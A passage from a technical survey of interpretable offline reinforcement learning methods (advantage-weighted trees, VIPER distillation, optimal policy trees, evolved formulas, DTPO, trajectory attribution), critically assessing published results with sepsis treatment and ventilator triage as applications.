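Suppose a leaf contains three records of action A, each with an estimated advantage of -1, and one record of action B with an estimated advantage of +1. With $\beta = 1$, the A records weigh 0.37 each, or 1.10 together, and the B record weighs 2.72. The tree therefore recommends B, although physicians chose A three times out of four. These weights give the four records an effective sample size of only 1.9. If B's true advantage were 0, a correct estimate would give its record a weight of 1 and the tree would recommend A, so one overestimated value can overturn a majority.

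With $\beta = 2$, A would score higher, at 1.82 to 1.65. The choice of $\beta$ also matters in larger leaves. In the earlier example, physicians gave treatment A to 60% of patients (80% survived), B to 25% (84%) and C to 15% (90%). On the scale from -100 to +100, the advantages are -5, +3 and +15. The tree recommends A if $\beta$ is above about 14 and C if it is lower. A high $\beta$ therefore leads to the same recommendation as the most-common-treatment rule, and a low $\beta$ to the same one as the outcome-guided rule, so researchers should report what each leaf would recommend at several values.

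The original AWR algorithm estimated advantages from recorded returns, while later versions use a learned Q-function. With recorded returns, one patient's unexpected recovery adds weight to every dose in that stay. A Q-function removes much of this noise, but it may overestimate a treatment's value for every patient who received it, and averaging over many patients in a large leaf would not correct that error.

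Researchers can easily add precautions such as capping the weights and setting the minimum leaf size by effective sample size instead of by the number of records. *CAWR* (2025) proposes a "corruption-averse" form of AWR. Results for readable trees are harder to find. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly by gradient descent while interacting with an environment, but leaves combining it with AWR to future work.

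### Using returns without a value function

A simpler approach dispenses with the Q-function. Koirala and Fleming (2024), in *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression*, propose two such methods. The return-weighted policy predicts the recorded action from the state and minimises

$$\sum_i \tilde R_i^{\,p}\,\big(a_i-\pi(s_i)\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde R_i$ is the discounted return from that step onwards, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset. At $p = 0$ this is plain imitation, and higher values favour steps with high returns. The return-conditioned policy weights all steps equally but takes the time step and the return still to come as extra inputs. When the policy runs, the user sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives.

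On six D4RL datasets without expert data, the return-weighted policy averaged 60.3 and the return-conditioned policy 63.6. Published averages for the same datasets were 42.2 for imitation with a neural network, 65.5 for CQL and 67.5 for IQL. The tree methods trained in seconds or minutes on an ordinary processor. They also scored far above CQL on the mixed medium and expert data. That gap is weak evidence for trees, because Koirala and Fleming limited the competing methods to one hour of training.

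Both policies use XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The return-weighted policy usually had 100 trees with up to 11 levels, which allows about 205,000 leaves. The return-conditioned policy usually had 1,000 trees with up to 6 levels, which allows 64,000. Koirala and Fleming call the policies explainable because one can rank the inputs by importance and inspect individual trees. For Hopper, the most important inputs were the angular velocity and angle of the foot joint. In the ensemble for balancing a pole on a cart, one tree mostly pushes the cart towards the side where the pole leans. That tree is easy to understand, but the policy's action depends on the sum of all the trees, so these are post-hoc explanations.

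Adding an IQL critic raised the averages to 73.0 and 73.4. This version makes ten random variations of the ensemble's action and takes the one that the critic, a neural network, rates highest, so its decisions are even harder to follow.

When the whole reward was delayed until the end of each Hopper run, the return-weighted policy lost at most 6% of its score. The return-conditioned policy lost 19% on the medium data and 58% on the medium-expert data. This difference matters for medicine, where the main reward usually comes at the end.

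A different weakness appears on the sepsis task, where both methods can favor a common treatment over a more effective one. Without discounting, the rescaled return is 1 for every survivor and 0 for every patient who died. The return-weighted method therefore imitates the treatment of survivors and gives no weight to patients who died, and the return-conditioned method does much the same if the target is +100. Of the 200 patients in the leaf, 165 survived, of whom 96 had received treatment A, 42 B and 27 C. A tree fitted to survivors recommends A because it was common, although it had the lowest survival rate of the three.

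### What happens with a single tree

In the bachelor's thesis *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL* at Delft University of Technology, Polenciuc (2025) replaced the return-conditioned ensemble with trees that a person might read. The thesis covers nine D4RL datasets for the three simulated robots and compares one tree for all of a robot's joints with a separate tree for each joint. The table gives average scores, and the size limits in the last column apply to each joint's tree.

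| Size limit | One tree | One tree per joint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 levels or 8 leaves | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| 5 levels or 32 leaves | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| 20 levels and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 | 38.1 |
| 30 levels, any number of leaves | 63.6 | not tested |
| 1,000 trees (XGBoost) | 76.8 | – |

Trees with up to 32 leaves achieved about 14% of the ensemble's score, and those with up to 8 leaves about 10%. Only trees far too large to audit came close to the ensemble. Using a separate tree for each joint scored higher than using a single tree at 1,024 leaves per tree, and Polenciuc suggests that splitting the policy this way makes better use of a limited number of leaves. But the split policies for HalfCheetah and Walker2d use six trees each, so they can have six times as many leaves in total.

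A single large tree scored 79.9 on Hopper's medium data, and the ensemble scored 66.0. Polenciuc chose that tree from many configurations by its simulator score, while the ensemble had fixed settings, so the comparison favours the tree.

The target return caused further problems. Polenciuc tested one unchanged tree on Hopper's medium-expert data with five random seeds, which vary the starting conditions. At a target of 0.85 on the rescaled range, its score ranged from 13.6 to 97.8. With one seed, raising the target from 0.85 to 0.90 raised the score from 58.6 to 113.5. Two of the seeds gave identical scores at all four published targets, which suggests that the runs were not all independent. Polenciuc also chose the best target for each seed by running the policy, which nobody could do with patients. The target return also makes decisions harder to check, because the same physical state can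 lead to different actions depending on the total reward collected earlier, which a reviewer has to reconstruct.

Small trees may still be able to control the robots despite these results. The fitting procedure picks splits that reduce the error in predicted joint torques, whether or not those errors affect the return. A tree limited to 32 leaves may therefore use most of them on differences that hardly matter for walking. The results also don't carry over directly to sepsis, where the policy chooses from 25 dose pairs instead of setting several torques precisely.

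### Trees fitted to estimated outcomes

Dividing each treatment's survivor count by the probability of receiving that treatment corrects the bias towards common treatments. In the leaf of 200 patients, this gives 96/0.60 = 160 for A, 42/0.25 = 168 for B and 27/0.15 = 180 for C, so the tree recommends C. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* calls this outcome-weighted learning and points out that it turns the search for a policy into weighted classification, which standard tree programs can perform.

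Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020) go further with optimal policy trees, which use an estimated outcome for every patient under every treatment. For a single choice among several treatments, they first fit one model for the probability $\hat p_{ia}$ that patient $i$ receives treatment $a$ and another for the outcome $\hat y_{ia}$. They then combine the two:

$$\Gamma_{ia} = \hat y_{ia} + \frac{\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)}{\hat p_{ia}}\,\big(y_i-\hat y_{ia}\big).$$

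This is the doubly robust correction for a single decision. For a given set of leaves, the best treatment in each leaf is the one with the best total of $\Gamma_{ia}$. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the splits to improve the total over the whole tree. The standard greedy procedure instead fixes each split before considering the ones below it.

The models for probabilities and outcomes can be as complicated as necessary because the tree's user never has to read them, but they affect the tree's quality. Suppose the outcome model predicts an 80% chance of survival with a drug that a patient had a 5% chance of receiving. If she received it and survived, her value of $\Gamma$ is 4.8, and if she received it and died, it is -15.2. Such values average out over many patients, but a few of them can determine the treatment chosen for a small leaf.

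In simulations with 10 features and 100 to 5,000 patients, the trees quickly found near-optimal policies when the treatment effect had the form of a small tree, however complicated the patients' outcomes were otherwise. When the effect was a quadratic function of the features, the trees levelled off at a worse result than the black-box methods. This supports using a tree when a few thresholds determine who benefits. However, the simulated outcomes had little random noise, and recorded features fully determined the probability of treatment, so the simulations did not test how the methods handle hidden causes.

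Amram and colleagues also studied more than 100,000 visits by people with type 2 diabetes in Boston. A policy tree with 10 leaves performed about as well as the best tree from an older method, which had 21 leaves. The older method uses the same splits to predict outcomes and to choose treatments, so some of its leaves only improve the predictions. The new trees needed about 1,000 visits to match the old ones' performance with 50,000. However, a random forest estimated the outcomes of treatments that patients had not received, so both methods' scores depend on its estimates. In a separate study of grocery prices, optimised trees raised predicted revenue by 77% and greedy trees by 66%. All three researchers worked for the company Interpretable AI.

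The method covers a single decision. In sepsis, the result of today's dose also depends on later doses, so the outcome model requires an assumption about them.

### Choosing today's tree with tomorrow's in mind

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) explain why computing the best unrestricted policy and then fitting trees to it is risky. Each decision in that policy is chosen on the assumption that the best decisions will follow, but the trees fitted to later steps may be unable to represent those decisions.

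Suppose a hospital can treat a patient today or wait for a test. Treating today gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting gives 90% if tomorrow's dose depends on the test result, and 60% if every patient gets the same dose. The best unrestricted policy is to wait. If the decision tree that sets tomorrow's dose is too small to include the test result, treating today is better, but a tree fitted to the unrestricted policy still recommends waiting.

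A tree fitted to data weighted by IQL's advantages has the same problem, because IQL calculates those advantages as if good recorded actions will follow. One possible remedy is to estimate the finished tree's own Q-values with fitted Q evaluation, use them to compute new advantages and refit the tree.

Grand-Clément and colleagues avoid the problem by working backwards from the last decision. For each period $t$, their algorithm looks for a tree policy $\pi_t$ that minimises

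$$\sum_s\Big[c(s,\pi_t(s))+\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,\pi_t(s))\,v_{t+1}(s')\Big],$$

where $c$ is a cost and $v_{t+1}$ is the expected later cost under the trees already chosen. The sum gives rare and common states equal weight, because how often patients reach each state depends on earlier decisions that the algorithm has yet to make.

The result may not be the best set of trees. Finding the best set is computationally hard even for one decision, and the best tree policy may depend on the patient's history even when the best policy using the full state does not. A small tree can make a fully observable problem partially observable, because a leaf that merges several states doesn't show which one the patient is in, and earlier observations can help identify it.

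The application was rationing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. The data came from 807 hospital stays in the Bronx between March and May 2020. All the patients went on a ventilator, and 543 died. The policy determines who gets a ventilator when there are too few, and who keeps it after 48 and 120 hours. The results in the table come from a simulation with 180 ventilators, which assumes that 99% of the patients denied one, or taken off one early, would die.

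| Rule | Average deaths | Deaths above 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State guidelines of 2015 | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree using only the SOFA score | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted policy using the SOFA score | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The tree has about 22% fewer excess deaths than the state guidelines. Restricting the policy to trees adds 5.6 deaths. When ventilators run short, the tree excludes patients with a SOFA score of 11 or more at the first decision and 10 or more at later checks. The state guidelines exclude more people. More than 40% of those they turned away at the first decision would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 33% of all patients, so choosing at random would have been better at that point.

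Adding age made the tree worse. The tree with age excluded 234 patients on average, compared with 192 for the tree without it. Grand-Clément and colleagues offer two explanations. The more convincing one is that extra variables divide the patients among more states, which leaves fewer records for estimating each transition. They also suggest that age may predict deaths from COVID-19 poorly, but the survivors in their data were significantly younger.

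The main weakness is that the hospital never ran out of ventilators, so nobody in the data lost one early. The researchers therefore assumed a death rate after exclusion, with advice from clinicians. They also built and tested the rules on the same patients, although a rule with two thresholds has little room to overfit.

For sepsis, working backwards would produce a separate tree for each of the 18 steps, which is too much to read. A single tree for all steps would be easier for staff, but the algorithm could not then choose the later decisions before the earlier ones.

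### Evolving formulas on a learned model

Some policies are easier to write as formulas than as trees. A tree needs many leaves to approximate a controller whose output is proportional to the error, but a formula needs only one multiplication. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) search for such formulas, intended for use in industrial plants.

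One method first trains neural networks on logged data to predict the next state and, where necessary, the reward. These networks form a world model, a stand-in for the real system. The method then generates up to 1,000 random formulas, runs each one in the model from a fixed set of starting states and records its return. It keeps good formulas, swaps parts between them, adjusts their constants and adds new random formulas. After 1,000 rounds, it outputs the best formula found at each level of complexity.

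The complexity score is the sum of 1 for each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for each division and 5 for each "if", so $2\theta + \dot\theta$ scores 5. An engineer can change these values to discourage operations that colleagues find hard to follow.

In the mountain-car problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The simplest formula pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which got it to the top from every starting position tested. Somewhat longer formulas had a median penalty of 41.8 in the model, close to the 41.0 of the neural network, which would have scored 1,581 for complexity.

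For balancing a pole on a cart, Hein and colleagues compared this search, which evolves formulas for return, with evolving formulas to imitate the network. When they tested both kinds on the true dynamics, the formulas evolved for return did better at almost every level of complexity and varied less between runs. At complexity 11 and above, their median result also beat the network's. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had exploited errors in the world model, which the short formulas were too simple to do. This suggests that readability can protect against a flawed model, but the evidence comes from one small problem with four inputs.

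The data were also unusually favourable. For both problems, the logs contained 10,000 steps of random actions in a simulator, so they covered many combinations that operators of a real plant would never try. With a log from one cautious operator, the model's predictions would be unreliable for any combination outside that log, and the search would favour formulas that scored well because of the model's errors.

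Hein and colleagues also used the Industrial Benchmark, the simulator behind NeoRL's industrial task. The policy receives only part of the simulator's state, so the world model uses 30 steps of history with six observations each. A formula with all 180 values as possible inputs would need a short summary of that history to stay readable.

More recent methods for learning readable rules often require interaction with the environment. *BASIL* (2025) evolves ordered lists of if-then rules and reports results comparable to deep reinforcement learning on pole balancing, the mountain car and a two-link pendulum, but its search requires this interaction. A natural offline version would run the search inside a learned model, with the same dependence on the model's accuracy.

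### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they require besides the logs.

| Method | Needs | Size of the policy | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree weighted by IQL advantages | Learned Q- and V-functions | Set by the user | One overrated action can decide a leaf, especially with a low $\beta$ |
| Return-weighted or return-conditioned trees | Returns only | 100 to 1,000 trees for good scores | A lucky outcome affects every step of its trajectory |
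| Optimal policy tree | Treatment probabilities and an outcome model, for one decision | 10 leaves for diabetes | Rarely used treatments produce extreme estimates |
| Trees chosen backwards | Transition probabilities for every state and action | One small tree per decision time | Extra variables leave too few records per state |
| Evolved formula | A model that stays accurate over whole runs | Complexity of about 1 to 15 | The search can exploit errors in the model |

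Matsson and colleagues propose a tree that models usual practice. It needs none of these extras, and noise in the outcomes can't affect its recommendations, so it remains the baseline for all of them.

For sepsis, the advantage-weighted tree is the most practical next step. It handles sequences, produces one policy for all time steps and can recommend only treatments that physicians gave to a patient in the same leaf. A sensible first test would use data generated from ICU-Sepsis to see how much the tree's exact survival rate varies with $\beta$. Evolved formulas suit DMSD and NeoRL's industrial task better, because the actions are continuous and a simulator can test whether a formula works outside the learned model.

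## Distilling a neural network into a tree, or optimising the tree directly

Distillation is the natural way to make BCQ and CQL interpretable, because both produce a Q-function. For any state, the Q-function gives the dose that a tree should copy and an estimate of how much return would be lost by choosing each other dose. The alternative is to search directly for the tree with the highest return, whether or not it behaves like the network.

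### How VIPER distils a network

The standard distillation method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed for simulated games and control problems. It starts with a trained network, the teacher, and repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In the first round the current policy is the teacher, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
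2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this collection, picking states more often if a mistake there could be costly.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set with a standard program.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

The reason for this design is an identity that Bastani and colleagues prove for tasks of fixed length. If $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the teacher's value functions and $\pi$ is the tree, the return lost by using the tree is

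$$V^*(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big].$$

The average is over the states that the tree reaches, so the tree has to run during training. Each mistake is weighted by how much reward it loses, so the number of mistakes alone is a poor guide to the tree's performance. In one example, a policy that agrees with the teacher everywhere except at one junction gets no reward, while another that disagrees almost everywhere gets nearly the full reward.

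VIPER approximates the loss from a mistake by its worst case, $V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a)$. Suppose the teacher's Q-values for the 25 dose pairs range from 70 to 74 for one patient and from 10 to 70 for another. The weights are then 4 and 60, so VIPER draws the second patient's record 15 times as often.

The weights make the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, with seven named inputs in place of the screen image, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger, an earlier method without weights, needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Even a 127-node tree is too large for most readers to follow, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that software could check. In a simplified Pong, a software check showed that a 31-node tree could miss the ball near the edge of the screen. They added one node and proved that the new tree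 never loses.

That proof requires the rules of the game, and nobody has such rules for sepsis. Another of their checks needs only the tree, and measures how far the inputs can move before the action changes. It took under 3 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network, a comparable check took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and had not finished after an hour on a fifth. A hospital could use the same calculation to find patients whose recommended dose would change if a reading shifted by less than the monitor's error.

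### What breaks when the data are fixed

VIPER cannot carry out its first step offline, because nobody can run the tree on patients to see which states follow. All the published tests described here had a simulator. In one of them, VIPER used about 4.7 million steps of experience to extract a tree, on top of the steps used to train the network. The sepsis data of Raghu and colleagues contain at most about 322,000 steps.

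The simplest substitute is to have the teacher label the logged states, then fit the tree once to those labels. This still improves on fitting a tree to weighted records, because the teacher can label a state even if the physician chose a different dose. But the logged states are the ones patients reached under physicians' care. If the tree undertreats a patient for twelve hours, the patient may enter a condition that physicians would have prevented and for which the tree has few examples. The $H^2\epsilon$ bound on mistakes from the first section does not cover this case, because it assumes that the recorded states come from the policy the learner imitates.

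Agreement with the teacher on held-out records can be high despite this failure. A more informative check is to measure agreement separately at states that followed a dose the tree would also have given, because these resemble the states the tree would produce. If agreement is lower there than elsewhere, errors are likely to accumulate when the tree is in use.

VIPER's weights also need changing, because the minimum in the formula includes doses that no physician gave, and CQL lowers the values of such doses by design. Suppose physicians gave one kind of patient only two doses, with values of 60 and 70, and CQL has pushed the value of a third down to -30. VIPER's weight is then 100 instead of 10, and the tree's splits are used to avoid an apparent danger created by CQL's penalty. Taking the minimum only over doses that pass BCQ's frequency threshold would avoid this.

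Distilling a BCQ policy into a tree can reintroduce rare doses that BCQ had excluded, because BCQ excludes doses state by state and a leaf merges many states. If the teacher recommends dose A for 70 patients in a leaf and dose B for the other 30, the tree recommends A for all 100, even if physicians never gave A to patients like those 30. Researchers should apply BCQ's frequency threshold again to the finished tree's recommendations and report in how many recorded states the recommended dose falls below it.

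The other substitute is a learned simulator, like the world model of Hein and colleagues. Running VIPER inside it generates the states that the tree would reach. However, a poor tree soon takes simulated patients into states that the records barely cover, where the teacher's labels are as unreliable as the model's predictions. Ending a simulated stay when the patient's state has no close neighbours in the data would limit how many of these labels the tree learns from.

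Choosing the final tree is also harder offline, because it requires off-policy evaluation. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds for Pong. Picking the best-scoring of 80 trees would inflate the chosen tree's score, as with the AI Clinician's 500 candidates. Fixing the number of rounds in advance and keeping the last tree avoids this bias.

Researchers could use ICU-Sepsis to measure how much these restrictions matter. They could distil the same teacher once from a fixed dataset and once with the full loop, then calculate both trees' exact survival rates.

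### Why the best imitation may not be the best tree

Grand-Clément and colleagues' warning about fitting small trees to an unrestricted policy also applies to VIPER. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, illustrate this with a three-lane road 50 units long. Lane one is safe but gives 10% less reward per unit travelled. Lanes two and three have potholes, each of which deducts 5 points. The teacher policy weaves between lanes to avoid them, which requires many splits on position. The best tree with only a few splits stays in lane one and scores 45. VIPER's tree still imitates the weaving and hits potholes. By the same rules, a tree that always used lane two would hit about 17 potholes and score around -33.

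A second cause is that some splits are wasted on states the finished policy never reaches. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that VIPER did significantly worse than the best tree of the same size for this reason. The waste arises partly because VIPER's training set keeps the teacher's states from the first round.

They could make the comparison because their own method, OMDT, finds the best tree of a given size and proves that no better one exists. It turns the choice of splits, thresholds and leaf actions into one large optimisation problem for a commercial solver. In 8 of 13 small test problems, trees with seven decision nodes came close to the best unrestricted policy. This result is encouraging for readable policies in general, but OMDT needs every transition probability, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially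 with problem size.

ICU-Sepsis does supply the probabilities. With 716 states, 47 features and seven decision nodes, the problem would have roughly a quarter of a million variables. The solver might not finish, but even an unfinished run would give an upper limit on how well any tree of that size could perform. That limit would show how much performance is lost by keeping the tree readable and how much is lost through a particular fitting method.

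### Turning questions into actions

Topin and colleagues wanted to search for the best tree with ordinary reinforcement learning, without knowing the transition probabilities. They made each question in the tree an action, which turns the problem into an iterative bounding Markov decision process.

For a patient with a mean blood pressure of 58, the policy starts with only the widest possible range for each feature, say 30–150 for pressure. It can check whether the pressure is below 65, which narrows the range to 30–65 and leaves the patient's state unchanged. It can then check another feature, such as lactate, or give a dose. Giving a dose moves the patient to the next state and resets all the ranges. Each check gives a fixed reward $\zeta$, normally slightly negative, which discourages large trees.

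A state consists of the original features $s$ and a lower and upper bound on each, but the policy may use only the bounds. If it could use $s$, it would need no questions to choose a dose, and its decisions would not form a tree. With only the bounds, the policy is a decision tree in which the widest bounds are the root, each question is a split, and each dose is a leaf. A neural network can therefore represent the policy during training, and a short program can then convert it exactly into a tree.

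Topin and colleagues add a second Q-function that uses the full state to improve the learning targets but does not choose actions. In a production task where some items must be made before others, their trees averaged about four levels, compared with about six for VIPER, and earned almost the same reward. At a fixed depth on the pothole road, their method consistently scored higher than VIPER because it could settle for staying in lane one.

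### Four cells and one question

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) explains why this approach often fails. A policy that uses only the bounds faces a partially observable problem, because the features are hidden. It must also be deterministic and memoryless, meaning that it always takes the same action for the same bounds. This equivalence between learning a tree and solving a partially observable problem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it connects tree learning with older results. Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard in general, so no method is likely to solve every large case efficiently.

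Their test problem is tiny. An agent starts in one of four cells and can move right, left, up or down. Every action taken in the goal cell earns 1 point, and the agent stays there. One question, whether $x$ is at most 1, is enough to choose a good move in every cell:

```
          x ≤ 1      x > 1
y > 1     right      down
y ≤ 1     right      goal
```

The learner can make one of four moves or query $x$ or $y$, which gives it six actions. With nine possible sets of bounds, there are $6^9$, or about ten million, deterministic policies. A computer could check them all, so NP-hardness does not explain a failure here.

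The table gives the expected return of several policies, calculated from the rules of the grid with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 0.5 for each question.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Always move right, never ask | 49.8 |
| Ask forever, never move | 50.0 |
| Ask about $x$, then move | 73.9 |
| Ask about $x$, and also about $y$ if $x \le 1$ | 73.7 |
| Move right or down at random, never ask | about 98 |

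The tree with one question is the best deterministic policy. Kohler and colleagues ran Q-learning with many combinations of settings, ten times each, for a million steps per run. The algorithm found this tree in only 3% of runs. On the ordinary grid, where the policy uses the coordinates directly, it found the best policy in 50% of runs. The rate was also 50% when the policy could use both the coordinates and the questions, so adding the questions as actions was not the main obstacle.

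The difficulty is that the widest bounds stand for different cells under different policies. An agent that always moves right ends up in the goal cell half the time and stuck in the upper right cell the other half, while an agent that follows the one-question tree is nearly always in the goal cell. The widest bounds therefore have a different value under each policy, and changing the action for one set of bounds changes the value of the others. Q-learning often settled on a tree with no questions.

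The 3% figure is an average over settings. With the best settings and a second Q-function like the one Topin and colleagues used, learning found the right tree in all ten runs. But Kohler and colleagues knew the right tree in advance and tried 768 combinations, whereas a hospital could not know the tree beforehand or try that many combinations.

The grid also discounts differently from the original method. Topin and colleagues apply a separate discount factor close to 1 to questions, so asking one has almost no effect on the return beyond its reward $\zeta$. Kohler and colleagues discount questions like moves, and each question also uses a step that could have earned a point in the goal cell. This is why their one-question tree is best only when questions earn a positive reward. With the separate factor set to 1, the tree would be best for any $\zeta$ between about -0.49 and 0. The grid experiments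 do not show how often Q-learning would find it in that case.

That objection does not apply to their second test, balancing a pole on a cart, which has no discounting. Topin and colleagues had reported average scores of 199 to 200 out of 200. In the attempted replication, the best settings averaged 53 with one learning algorithm and 139 with another, while a typical tree distilled from a network scored 185. The original paper left out some details, such as how it limited tree depth, so the replication may differ from it in important ways. The replication also appears in an appendix that may not have been peer reviewed.

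### When the difficulty disappears

As a control, Kohler and colleagues replaced the grid with a classification task. The learner sees one of four examples, may ask questions, and assigns one of two labels. The next example is drawn at random, whichever label the learner chose. Q-learning now consistently found the best tree.

Because labels have no effect on later examples, the mix of examples within each set of bounds never changes. The bounds are then enough to predict the reward, and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this construction to build classification trees. A single treatment decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival, has the same structure, but repeated dosing does not because each dose affects which patients later reach the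 same leaf.

Kohler and colleagues advise researchers to prefer imitation, or trees whose shape is fixed in advance, over attempts to overcome this partial observability. Their evidence supports that advice for online learning. It is weaker for offline learning, because all their experiments were online and their imitation methods could collect new states from a simulator. The grid experiments also stored every value in a table instead of using a neural network.

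Imitation can miss the best tree even on the grid. All moves are equally good in the goal cell, and a teacher that breaks ties in a fixed order often moves left there. Its policy then uses three different moves, but a tree with two leaves can represent only two. When the teacher broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the best tree. The same problem arises when two sepsis doses have values of 74.0 and 74.1, because noise determines which one becomes the label. A better method would give each leaf the well-supported dose with the highest total Q-value over its patients, so that near-ties hardly matter.

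### Two kinds of partial observability

The partial observability in the grid is artificial, because the data include the coordinates and the method withholds them so that the policy will form a tree. In hospital records, by contrast, the severity of an illness may be missing altogether.

The remedies differ. During training, a second Q-function can use every recorded feature, which helps with the artificial kind, but it cannot use an unmeasured confounder. History features can fill some gaps, but each one adds a question for the learner to consider and multiplies the possible sets of bounds. Distillation avoids the artificial kind while the teacher learns, but any confounding in the records still carries over to the teacher's Q-values and then to the tree.

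An offline version of iterative bounding would need no new data to answer the tree's questions. If a record lists a lactate of 3.1, a program can work out the answer to any question about lactate. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, say that the method requires a full description of the decision process, but Kohler and colleagues correctly reject this. The harder problem is that the patients within each set of bounds would be there as a result of physicians' decisions, and the tree's decisions would produce a different mix of patients.

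### Trees trained by gradients

Direct optimisation looks more promising with gradient-based methods. These can improve a neural network in small steps because its output changes smoothly with its weights, but a tree's output jumps at each threshold. One solution is to train a soft tree like POETREE's and turn its splits into ordinary yes-or-no ones at the end. According to Vos and Verwer, this conversion usually reduces performance considerably, as it did for POETREE.

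DTPO keeps ordinary splits throughout training. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each iteration, it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimates each action's advantage with a neural network. For each state, it raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the others. It then fits a new tree to these adjusted probabilities and keeps it if the estimated objective improves. After training, each leaf takes its most probable action. The neural network is used only in training, so the final policy is just the tree.

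DTPO limits only the number of leaves, and every new tree can have different splits, although Kohler and colleagues group it with methods that fix the tree's shape in advance. It probably avoids the problem with the four cells because the tree-fitting program has all the features of every state when it chooses a split, so the learner doesn't have to discover, one action at a time, that a feature is worth testing.

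Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 simulated tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER had the higher average score on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, though each average covers only three training runs. The table shows some of the larger differences and the score of VIPER's teacher.

| Task | VIPER's teacher | VIPER | DTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a hazardous 3D grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 |
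| Catching an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | -153.8 | -207.5 | -628.5 |

On the first two tasks, the teacher had learned little worth copying. Noughts and crosses is more informative, because the teacher was excellent and the small tree distilled from it still did worse than a tree optimised directly for return. DTPO's failures on the frozen lake and the pendulum show that it can converge to a poor tree when a much better one of the same size exists.

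A later gradient method (Marton et al., 2025) often needs extra measures to stabilise training, such as changing the batch size, before it matches imitation. Kohler and colleagues cite this as a sign that direct training remains difficult.

DTPO depends on new experience even more than VIPER does. It used about 15 million steps per task, and each round needs data from the latest tree. With a fixed dataset, researchers could run one round, starting from a tree that models physicians' usual practice and using advantages estimated from the records. The result would be close to the advantage-weighted tree of the previous section. A second round would need importance weights to correct for the difference between the new tree and the physicians' practice, and these weights become less reliable with each further change to the tree.

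## Keeping the neural network and explaining it from its data

On some tasks, such as controlling the simulated robots in Polenciuc's tests, readable trees have performed far worse than larger models. In such cases, researchers can keep the network and explain its decisions afterwards. One way is to identify the records behind a decision. A physician who can't follow 22,500 weights can still read a few patients' charts, though the charts are useful only if they influenced the decision.

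### Retraining without part of the data

Trajectory attribution looks for the recorded trajectories that led a policy to choose an action. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, proposed it for offline learning, as a complement to methods that rank the features of the current state. It has five steps:

1. A sequence model converts each trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar trajectories.
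2. A clustering algorithm groups the trajectories by their embeddings. The method also combines all the embeddings into one for the whole dataset.
3. The researchers train the policy on all the data, then train one more policy for each cluster on the data without that cluster.
4. For the decision in question, they compare each retrained policy's action with the original one and keep the clusters whose removal changes the action most.
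5. If several clusters remain, they choose the one whose removal changes the dataset's embedding least.

The last step favours the smallest change in the data that has the largest effect on the action. In the invented example below, a network trained on all the data selects vasopressor bin 3 for a patient.

| Cluster removed | Dose after retraining | Change in the dataset's embedding |
|---|---|---|
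| A: early shock, treated aggressively | bin 1 | 0.10 |
| B: mild cases | bin 3 | 0.30 |
| C: long stays with late shock | bin 1 | 0.35 |

Removing cluster A or C lowers the dose by two bins, but removing A changes the dataset less, so the method attributes the dose to A. A physician could then read typical charts from that cluster.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on a grid-world, two Atari games and HalfCheetah, using BCQ and another standard algorithm. In the grid-world, for example, they traced a move to the right to three trajectories. They also compared people's understanding of a simple navigation task with the trajectories the method selected.

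According to *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (2024), the original team provided code only for the grid-world, so others had to rebuild the remaining experiments. Another 2024 replication examined four claims and found partial support for three: that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state, that trajectories in a cluster share a high-level pattern, and that distant trajectories can influence a decision. It could not support the fourth, that people correctly identify the responsible trajectories, because the original human study was too limited.

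The first claim is weak evidence for attribution, since removing almost any data tends to make a policy worse. The claim about distant trajectories matters more for medicine. Q-learning passes values backwards from later states, so the dose chosen for a patient on the first day can depend on data from patients who resemble that patient only on the third day, and a search for patients who were similar on the first day would miss them.

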